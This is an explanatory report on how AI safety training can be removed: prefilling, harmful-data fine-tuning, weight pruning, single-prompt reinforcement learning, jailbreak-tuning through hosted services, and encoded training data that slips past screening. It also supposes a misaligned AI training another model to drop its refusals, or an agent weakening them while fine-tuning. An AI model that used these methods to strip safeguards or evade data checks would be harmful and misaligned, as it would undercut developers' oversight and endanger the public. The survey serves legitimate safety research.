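# Whether safety training survives modification by a more capable AI

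## What safety training is and which kinds of access can undo it

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to behave acceptably in other ways. Developers add it late, after the model has already learned a great deal, and other people can often change the model afterwards. Developers may let customers pay to adapt the model, or let anyone download it. Another AI, possibly a more capable one, could also make the changes. Whether the safety training survives depends first on what access the person or AI making the changes has to the model.

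In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence of trillions. As it does, the training process adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Post-training covers everything after that, from following instructions to using tools, and includes safety training. Much of the rest of post-training builds ability, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international expert report, notes that developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements.

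*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that removing it later is hard. Safety training, which comes after pretraining, therefore acts mostly on what a model will say. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which share the same pretraining but can behave very differently: the base model, one trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one further trained to be helpful even where that means being harmful.

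A model produces its answer one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the request and on the answer so far. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports that safety training often works by making refusal tokens very likely immediately after a harmful request. The model may still contain the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, but it rarely produces the opening words that would lead to one.

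### Refusal inside the model and filters around it

When a commercial chatbot turns a user away, the refusal may come from the model's own weights or from a filter, a separate classifier that reads the request or the answer and blocks it. Developers typically make such a classifier by fine-tuning a model (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) on pairs of prompts and responses with safety labels, as Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Refusal Looks Safe*.

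A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier are easy to confuse from outside, because Anthropic's programming interface returns the same "refusal" signal for both. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) tell customers to read a second field to learn which classifier, if any, blocked the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the areas the classifiers cover, including cyberattacks, biology and help with building competing AI models. Depending on the area, the system may pass a blocked request to a less capable model.

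Combining safeguards like this is called defence-in-depth. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes developers using safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage. But filters run on the developer's servers, so someone with a copy of the model can leave them out, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. This means that when a hosted chatbot refuses every harmful request in a test, the result is little evidence about its safety training, because the filters may be responsible for the refusals.

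### Five levels of access

People who audit AI systems usually distinguish three kinds of access, defined in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme for outside evaluators. A finer scale is more useful for describing attackers, because fine-tuning a model through a company's service is very different from holding its weights.

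An attacker who can only send prompts can use a jailbreak, an input that makes the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The attacker can also repeat the same request. Most systems pick tokens partly at random, so a model that is very likely to refuse may still comply on another try.

Prefilling also lets an attacker write the beginning of the model's answer, which the model then continues. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, defines the attack as fixing the first *k* tokens of the response. If safety training mainly affects how an answer opens, an agreeable opening skips the point where the model would have refused, and the model continues from a context in which it seems to have agreed already. Prefilling began as an ordinary convenience, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends it for setting the format of an answer. A developer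 can disable it on a hosted model, and Bricken and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.8 does not normally allow it, but nobody can withdraw it from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change.

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes as it runs) so that its safeguards weaken. Prompting and prefilling are not tampering, because they don't alter the model.

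The most limited kind of access that allows tampering is a developer's fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and hosts the result. The training changes the model's weights, but the customer never sees them and can influence them only through the examples and perhaps a few settings. The developer can screen the uploads, test the new model before serving it, and keep its filters running. However, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for tampering, notes that attackers can craft training data that teaches harmful behaviour without setting off the checks.

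An attacker who holds the weights can modify and run the model outside the developer's control. They can fine-tune on any data, often with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They can also edit the weights directly, alter activations while the model runs, prefill responses freely, and make as many attempts as their hardware allows without being monitored. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could reverse a bad update to GPT-4o in April 2025 but cannot take back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

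Whoever runs the training process controls what the model learns, because they choose the data and rewards and decide whether to do safety training at all. OpenAI used this control when it tested gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that an extra stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that favoured compliance brought refusals close to zero and left the model's abilities intact. A skilled outsider with the weights could attempt the same. But only an insider has the original data, the earlier versions of the model, and access to the release process, so an insider's changes reach every user of the official model.

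Each level of access mostly includes the ones before it, so evidence from a higher level is also relevant to the lower ones. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that fine-tuning attacks gave conservative estimates of the worst that prompt-based attacks could do, tending to overstate the danger.

### Three roles for the AI

The attacker model is the AI that tries to remove or bypass safeguards, and the target model is the AI whose safeguards are being tested. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between them.

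In its most limited role, the AI is a tool. A person picks the method and runs it, and the AI does one piece of the work. Struppek and colleagues, for example, had an open model write the opening words for 20 of their 23 kinds of prefill attack. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which an attacker model keeps rewriting a request until the target gives a useful reply. The attacker model is still a tool here, because a person designed the loop.

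An agent that carries out an attack by itself gets a goal and some access. It chooses the method, reads the results and decides what to try next. The capability gap should matter more in this case, because the agent makes these decisions instead of a person.

The remaining role, an agent whose job is to train other models, has the widest access of all, and has it legitimately. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which fine-tuning for a harmless practical purpose weakens safeguards as a side effect. An agent told to make a model better at accounting, for example, could weaken its refusals without anyone intending it. The agent could also do so deliberately, and the finished model might look much the same in both cases.

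### Survival as a matter of cost

In principle, safety training cannot be permanent against someone who holds the weights. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make the work "sufficiently onerous". Tamper resistance is therefore the amount of effort needed to make the safeguards fail while keeping the model useful. Saying that safety training survives means that removing it takes more effort than a given attacker will put in.

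There is a limit to how much effort an attacker would put into removing safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) assumes that an attacker will not use a significant fraction of the compute that pretraining took, since with that much they could train their own model without safeguards. The limit is lower when someone has already removed the safeguards from an equally capable model and posted it online, because later attackers only need to download it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are in circulation.

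Fine-tuning away a model's safety training mainly takes compute, data, skill, and trial and error. Researchers most often report this effort in training steps, which track compute, but compute may be the smallest part. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, undoing its safety training might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also consider it unclear whether finding suitable training data is much of an obstacle. Trial and error is easier to overlook. An attack that fails with one set of training choices may succeed with another, so Hossain and colleagues gave most of their attacks 40 attempts on each model.

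A capable AI can supply some of these parts but not others. It cannot create processors, though it may use them more efficiently, and an agent whose job is training models already has access to them. It can write training examples if it does not refuse. Struppek and colleagues avoided refusals by using a model that had undergone abliteration, a weight edit that removes refusal without ordinary retraining. A stronger attacker model should help most with skill. Simple software can already try a list of settings, but if they all fail, someone has to work out why and think of a different approach. A defence that relies on removal being fiddly or obscure should therefore lose more of its value against a capable AI than one that increases the amount of computing needed.

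### Measuring harm and ability

The most common measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge scores as answered after the attack. This rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries.

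An attack's measured success rate depends even more on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests on each of three models. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also assessed whether the answers were specific and convincing. Of the 50 final answers they reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which makes the reason for the gap fairly clear.

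That stricter judge followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built to stop empty answers from counting as successes. An evaluator model decides whether the target refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Refusals and nonsense both score 0. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, the evaluator was off by 0.077 on average, while matching refusal phrases was off by 0.580. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so a high score shows that a model will give usable answers to forbidden questions but is much weaker evidence that it could help with very difficult tasks.

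For that reason, researchers also test the model's abilities. Hossain and colleagues use MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, and count an attack only if the model's score falls by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, searching for the most harmful-looking model can severely damage the model's abilities. One version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 59% to 18% on the benchmark. An attacker gains little from such a model, since a weaker one without safeguards would serve as well. The 10% limit is a convention, and Hossain and colleagues grant that some attacks may not require the model to keep its abilities.

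In a hypothetical example that combines the measures, a model answers 60% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so the limit is 54%. Testers send 100 harmful requests to the original model and to three tampered copies.

| Version | Requests not refused | Average quality of those answers | StrongREJECT score | MMLU-Pro | Successful tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 60% | – |
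| Copy A | 90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 57% | Yes |
| Copy B | 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 24% | No, ability lost |
| Copy C | 96 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 58% | No, answers nearly empty |

A ranking based only on refusals would put copy A last of the three tampered copies. Copy B would come first on StrongREJECT scores alone, because its answers sound specific and convincing even though it now fails most questions it used to get right.

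Suppose an engineer needed forty training runs, at $5 each, to produce copy A, and spent $3,000 worth of time choosing data and settings. Removing the safety training then cost $3,200. With an attacker model that can do the engineer's work, the total would be $200 plus the cost of running that model.

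## Fine-tuning open models until they stop refusing

In October 2023, three groups of researchers separately reported that a small amount of fine-tuning removes most refusals from an open-weight model. Each group tested this on Llama 2-Chat, the safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2, and at least one other model. They used the most direct form of the method, which is to pair harmful requests with answers that comply and train the model to reproduce those answers.

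### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They then sent it 330 harmful requests, from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Before the training, 0.3% of answers got the most harmful rating. Ten examples raised that to 50.0%, and 50 or 100 examples raised it to about 80%. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. The same group also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, which raised its share of most harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

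In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) checked whether this held across developers. They took eight models from five organisations, all with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and trained each on 100 examples, which took about an hour on one GPU. AI models wrote most of the data, with GPT-4 producing the questions and an older OpenAI model answering them, and people checked the final 100 pairs. The test used 200 requests from three categories of harm that the training data left out. The original models complied with 0% to 25.5% of these requests, and the fine-tuned ones with 98.0% to 99.5%. The training was entirely in English, but the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance also rose from 19.5% to 98.5% on the same questions in Chinese.

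Human raters for Yang and colleagues also put 76% of that Llama model's answers in the most harmful of five grades, so most of the answers contained harmful content and didn't just lack a refusal. The models also kept their abilities. No model's average over six benchmarks fell by more than one percentage point, though individual scores changed more, with Falcon-7B dropping from 27.2 to 20.8 on a set of reasoning tasks.

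In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which neither of the other groups tried. It was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used one GPU and a total budget of under $200, including the generation of training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned one refused 5. They counted refusals both by matching stock phrases and by having a person read every answer from the fine-tuned model, and reported the higher count. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 0.62 before fine-tuning and 0.63 after.

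| Study | Model | Examples | Reported cost | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 10 | Five training steps | Answers with the worst harm rating | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 100 | – | Answers with the worst harm rating | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | 100 | About one GPU hour | Requests answered | 0.0% | 99.5% |
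| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Unpublished | Under $200 | Requests refused | 95% | 0.6% |

The studies in the table used different requests and judges, so their rates don't show which attack was strongest. TamperBench later ran a common set of attacks on many models. Lermen and colleagues also did not score the quality of the answers, though they published samples. But the three studies agree that a small amount of fine-tuning can largely undo safety training. Meta had used around 100,000 examples for safety training, by Yang and colleagues' count, and fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to undo most of its effect.

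### Why a few examples are enough

The leading explanation, which also accounts for prefilling, is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests. Starting the base model's answers with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, depending on the phrase, even though that model had no safety training. The rate for Google's Gemma-7B base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned from pretraining alone that a text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could get most of its effect by making those openings likely.

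To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the base and safety-trained models along the same harmful answers, token by token. The probabilities that the two models assigned differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The chance that a model gives a particular harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

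The probability of a full answer is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose safety training has reduced the first factor to 0.001, while the second is still 0.9. The full answer then has a probability of 0.0009. If fine-tuning raises the first factor to 0.9, that probability rises to 0.81, even though the model has learned nothing new about the subject of the request.

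Fine-tuning also acts most strongly on those early tokens. It reduces the total error, which is the sum of −log P(token) over all tokens, so improbable tokens contribute most. In the example, the opening contributes about 6.9 (using natural logarithms) and the rest about 0.1. Qi and colleagues measured the same imbalance when they trained Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The early tokens had the largest errors and changed the weights most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

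Safety training affects only the opening of a response, for two fairly mundane reasons. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start with half a harmful answer and then break off. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuations that the training would need to penalise.

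If the explanation is right, protecting the first few tokens should protect the model. Qi and colleagues tested this with a fine-tuning procedure that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens of an answer. After training on the harmful examples, Llama 2-Chat's attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma's was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the intervention changed little else. As a defence, it works only where the developer runs the training, because someone who holds the weights would use ordinary fine-tuning.

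A second experiment suggests that the depth of safety training only partly explains how easily refusals can be removed. Qi and colleagues trained the model to return to a refusal even after the start of a harmful answer. This cut the success rate of prefilling attacks that supplied five harmful tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the refusals, although in several cases less completely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports another way to deepen safety training. Presenting training examples in stages made unsafe tokens less likely throughout the answer, with a total effect about three times that of standard training. The paper attributes the model's better resistance to prefilling to this change.

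### How refusal changes while knowledge stays

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether refusal depends on weights that a model's other abilities don't need. It scored every weight in Llama 2-Chat for its importance to refusing harmful requests and for its importance to following ordinary instructions. Setting to zero weights that scored high on the first but not the second, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ability tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally.

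They also used a similar method to remove components from the model's weight matrices. A weight matrix is equivalent to a sum of simple components, and its rank is the number of components it needs. The matrices in the 7-billion-parameter model have ranks of up to 4,096. Removing fewer than 100 components, about 2.5%, was enough to break refusal. In one version, the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and its accuracy was still 0.58.

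When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, without excluding those that ordinary tasks also need, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Refusing well depends on understanding the request, so it shares many weights with other tasks. The 3% is the part they could separate from ability, in one model family. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

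Freezing that 3% of weights does not protect refusal from fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze weights, starting with those most important to safety, and then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples. With nothing frozen, it failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. With 67% of all its weights frozen, it still failed to refuse 89%. Refusal depends on that small set of weights, but fine-tuning can weaken it by changing others.

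LoRA exploits this room for small changes. For an input *x*, a layer that used to compute *Wx* computes

*Wx* + *BAx*

where *W* holds the original weights and *A* and *B* are the small added matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *A* and *B* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An update of that size has little room to store new expertise, but a change in whether the model agrees to answer doesn't require any.

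A small update can still do a lot of damage. Removing the single component most important to safe answers, one of 4,096, cut the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' model to 0.38. In the fine-tuning attacks, the training data seems to protect the model's knowledge. Once an answer has begun, the model already assigns high probability to most of the remaining text, so the training does little to change anything except whether the model complies. This fits the nearly unchanged benchmark scores that Yang and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues measured.

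### Losing refusals by accident

If the early tokens are so easy to shift, training on harmless data might shift them too. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on three popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of test requests whose responses received the most harmful rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly, and from 0% to 18.8% with LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca. Safety declined unevenly across categories, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones. More aggressive training settings generally made the decline worse.

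For an AI agent whose job is to improve a model at some task, the danger is that the task score gives no warning. The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues reports both numbers side by side for three harmless tasks:

| Training task | Llama 2-Chat's task score | Llama 2-Chat's harmful answers | Gemma's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 25.5 → 51.7 | 1.5% → 23.4% | 1.8% → 2.0% |
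| Writing database queries | 14.9 → 99.1 | 1.5% → 15.4% | 1.8% → 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 25.5 → 41.7 | 1.5% → 3.3% | 1.8% → 2.9% |

An agent that looked only at the database score would see a great success and miss a tenfold rise in harmful answers. But Gemma hardly changed in any of the three cases, and Llama 2-Chat hardly changed after the mathematics training. So fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident, but how much depends on the model and the data, and an agent or its supervisor would have to measure the loss each time.

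How much safety training a model appears to lose also depends on how its answers are scored. Wei and colleagues found a 94% attack success rate after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, a small part of the collection that gave 16.1% in the 2023 study. The training settings differed, but so did the scoring. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, while the 2023 study counted only answers that GPT-4 gave the most harmful grade. The lower figure is the better guide to how often such a model would do something seriously harmful.

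Screening the data has limited benefit because these collections were already harmless. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) describes a related case in models that process both images and text. Their training data contained some harmful samples, and retraining without those samples only partly restored safety. With the harmful samples included, LoRA reduced safety more than training all the weights did, so changing fewer parameters didn't protect the models either.

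An agent that wanted to preserve a model's safety training during fine-tuning would have some easy options. Adding 500 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of an answer worked better. With this limit, Llama 2-Chat's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on the summarising task was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its task score of 50.1 was almost as high as without the limit.

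### GRP-Obliteration: one prompt and a judge

The 2023 attacks needed example answers, which someone had to collect or have another model write. Later variants changed the examples. Jailbreak-tuning, for instance, trains on requests phrased as jailbreaks, and *Illusory Safety* (2025) covers its use on open and closed models. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft method that needs no example answers, only one harmful request and a second AI model to act as judge.

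The method adapts group relative policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning. The target model writes several answers to the same request, and the judge, GPT-4.1, scores each for how directly it addresses the request, how harmful it is and how much detail it gives. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The objective also penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour, which helps preserve its abilities. Because the model learns from its own answers, the method doesn't need examples of harmful answers.

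The single training prompt was a mild request concerning misinformation. It did not mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content, as Microsoft (2026) points out in its account of the work. Before training on this prompt, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with 13% of the requests in Sorry-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories of harm. Afterwards it complied with 93%, including most requests in categories far from misinformation.

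Russinovich and colleagues tested 15 open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. They multiplied each model's attack success rate by the share of its ability that remained after the attack, so attacks that badly damaged the model scored low. Training on the single prompt averaged 79% on this combined score and training on a full set averaged 81%, so the additional data made little difference. Publicly available abliterated versions of the same models averaged 69%.

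GPT-OSS-20B's results are less uniform than the headline figure suggests. On three other benchmarks its attack success rate rose from zero to between 91% and 96%, but on StrongREJECT it reached only 46%. StrongREJECT also scores the quality of answers, so the model had probably stopped refusing almost everywhere but often gave answers of limited use. Its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 0.69 to 0.59, while its MMLU score rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

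The single-prompt training may also have changed more than the model's opening words. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests on a scale from 0 to 9, before and after the training. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and the model rated 93 of the requests as less harmful than before. They interpret this as a shift in the model's general notion of harm, which would explain why training on one prompt affects so many categories. The evidence is only suggestive, because a rating is also an output, and a more permissive model might give lower ratings without any deeper change in how it represents harm.

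A comparison with image generators supports the idea that fine-tuning releases abilities a text model already has. Russinovich and colleagues applied their method to a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion, using 200 prompts for sexual images. Harmful output in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but violent and disturbing images increased much less. They suggest that removing the safety training was not enough because the image model had only patchy knowledge of the other categories. A language model, by contrast, already has broad knowledge from pretraining.

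GPT-4.1 was a tool in this experiment, but it did more than the AI used in 2023 because it took over deciding which answers to reinforce. People still wrote the scoring criteria, closed loopholes that let the target model score well without really complying, and adjusted the training for each model family to avoid damaging its abilities. The method removes most of the cost of data but not the trial and error, and it adds some compute because the target must generate many answers and the judge model must read them.

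### Compute and expert time

Ordinary fine-tuning has become very cheap. *Badllama 3* (2024) removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 8B in five minutes on one GPU, for less than $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. By its estimate, the same job had taken hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The result is a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of the model.

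*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) reports that fine-tuning a much larger open-weight model, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, cut its refusals on a standard test from 100% to 5%. The refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers. The fine-tuning took less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of an expert's time. At $100 an hour, that time would cost $1,000, more than twice as much as the compute.

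## Fine-tuning closed models through a developer's service

In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service. Developers have since added checks to such services. They can do so because they run the training and keep the weights, whereas nobody supervises fine-tuning on downloaded weights.

### What a developer can check

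To fine-tune a model through OpenAI's service, a customer uploads a file of example requests, each with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Training takes minutes or hours, and the customer can then send requests to the new version as they would to any other OpenAI model.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks. Before training, the service scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and cancels the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. When a job fails, the service names the categories responsible,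 which helps honest customers fix their data but also gives an attacker some idea of what to change.

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists two more options. The developer can mix examples of refusals into the customer's data, and can filter requests and answers once the model is in use. According to the paper, stopping the attacks known at the time was fairly straightforward with a combination of these measures.

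A service also makes trial and error slower and more visible. Hossain and colleagues mostly allowed 40 attempts for each attack they ran on open models. At $50 per training job, a typical price in the 2025 experiments described below, 40 attempts would cost $2,000, and the developer would have a record of every one. The developer can also withdraw a fine-tuned model at any time. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with every version customers have fine-tuned.

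### Jailbreak-tuning

In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker adds the same jailbreak to every harmful request in the training data and pairs each request with an answer that complies. The jailbreak may have little effect on the original model, but the fine-tuned model learns to comply when it appears, so the attacker includes it in later requests too. *Illusory Safety*, an interim report on the work, suggests that repeating the jailbreak focuses the fine-tuning on one weak point in the model's safety training. The full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), leaves the explanation open.

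Murphy and colleagues tested the most powerful models that each company let customers fine-tune. These were five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, three of Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon offered for fine-tuning through its cloud. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI service did not. To get past the screening, they mixed 100 harmful examples with many more harmless ones.

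The most effective jailbreaks set the model's helpfulness against its safety training. Models fine-tuned with these jailbreaks reached StrongREJECT scores of about 0.8 or more. Before fine-tuning, the highest score among the models in *Illusory Safety* was 0.06. Several strong prompt-only jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, and 0.7 or more when the training requests also contained an innocuous style instruction. Such an instruction would not have worked as a jailbreak on the original model. Neutral additions had inconsistent effects on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

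Murphy and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on MMLU after fine-tuning, and three kept roughly their original scores. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, lost some ability with every kind of fine-tuning. Removing GPT-4.1's refusals took ten minutes of engineering time and less than an hour in total, so the checks added little time or effort to the attack.

The screening may still have reduced the damage. Google's service accepted any data, so Murphy and colleagues could compare their diluted dataset with an entirely harmful one. The entirely harmful dataset raised the harmfulness score about 50 percentage points more than the diluted one on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only 10 to 20 points more on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the diluted dataset had already brought the score close to the maximum. Forcing an attacker to dilute the data would therefore have protected the older model much more than the newer one.

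A filter on the model's answers would probably have worked better. *Illusory Safety* argues that even a simple one would have stopped the attacks it tested on closed models, because the harmful answers were in plain text. The experiments are strong evidence that safety training fails under this kind of fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence about the safety of a service that also filters the model's answers.

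Nearly all the tests used harmful questions and answers from a single dataset. StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the instructions would work. The tests also didn't cover agents that carry out long tasks.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that a misaligned AI with limited abilities might use a fine-tuning service to subvert a much more powerful model that is otherwise well behaved. The weaker model would only have to prepare a dataset and pay for the job, since the developer supplies the computing power and training software. The target's greater capability would give it little protection, because it does not control its own training.

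### Changes to the services since 2025

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were due to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. All five OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues attacked will be gone once GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down in January.

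Tessl, a company that makes tools for AI coding agents, links the decision to newer models requiring less fine-tuning. Security does not seem to be the reason. Microsoft has meanwhile extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its existing customers. The results for Google's and Amazon's services date from 2025 and may no longer hold.

### Why screening single examples is not enough

Most screening judges each training example separately, which works when the harm is visible in individual examples. Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a dataset can be harmful without any visibly harmful examples. Part of their dataset used harmless text to teach GPT-4 a private code, and the rest contained harmful material written in that code. The fine-tuned model acted on 99.4% of harmful requests written in the code but gave no harmful answers to the same kind of request in plain English.

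The attack defeated other safeguards as well as the data screening. The model would have behaved well in a safety test written in plain English, and a filter on its answers would have received only coded text. The model lost some ability when it used the code, though it still did better than large open models on a set of science questions. The attack's main weakness was that coded text looks strange, so a developer could reject any data that its screening system cannot decode, or screen the data with a more capable model that can break the code.

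Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that screening can fail even when every example is ordinary and readable. In their account, developers have to accept some requests that contain harmful text, because people have good reasons to ask a model to translate or classify it. Models also answer similar requests in slightly different ways, none of which looks suspicious. The choice of variant can therefore carry information that is not in the words themselves.

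As a harmless example, suppose a shop trains a model to open its messages with either "Hello" or "Good morning". In one training set, the greeting is random. In another, customers who have complained before always get "Hello". Any single example from the second set could have come from the first, but a model trained on the second set learns to reveal who has complained through its greeting. Someone checking the data would have to compare many examples to find the pattern.

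If individual examples in a malicious set look just like those in an honest set, a screener that judges them separately will flag both at about the same rate:

P(flag | example from malicious set) ≈ P(flag | example from honest set)

Making the screener stricter increases rejections of malicious and legitimate data equally. Using a more intelligent model doesn't help either, because no single example contains the evidence. This makes the problem harder to fix than the coded attack, which a more capable model could have caught.

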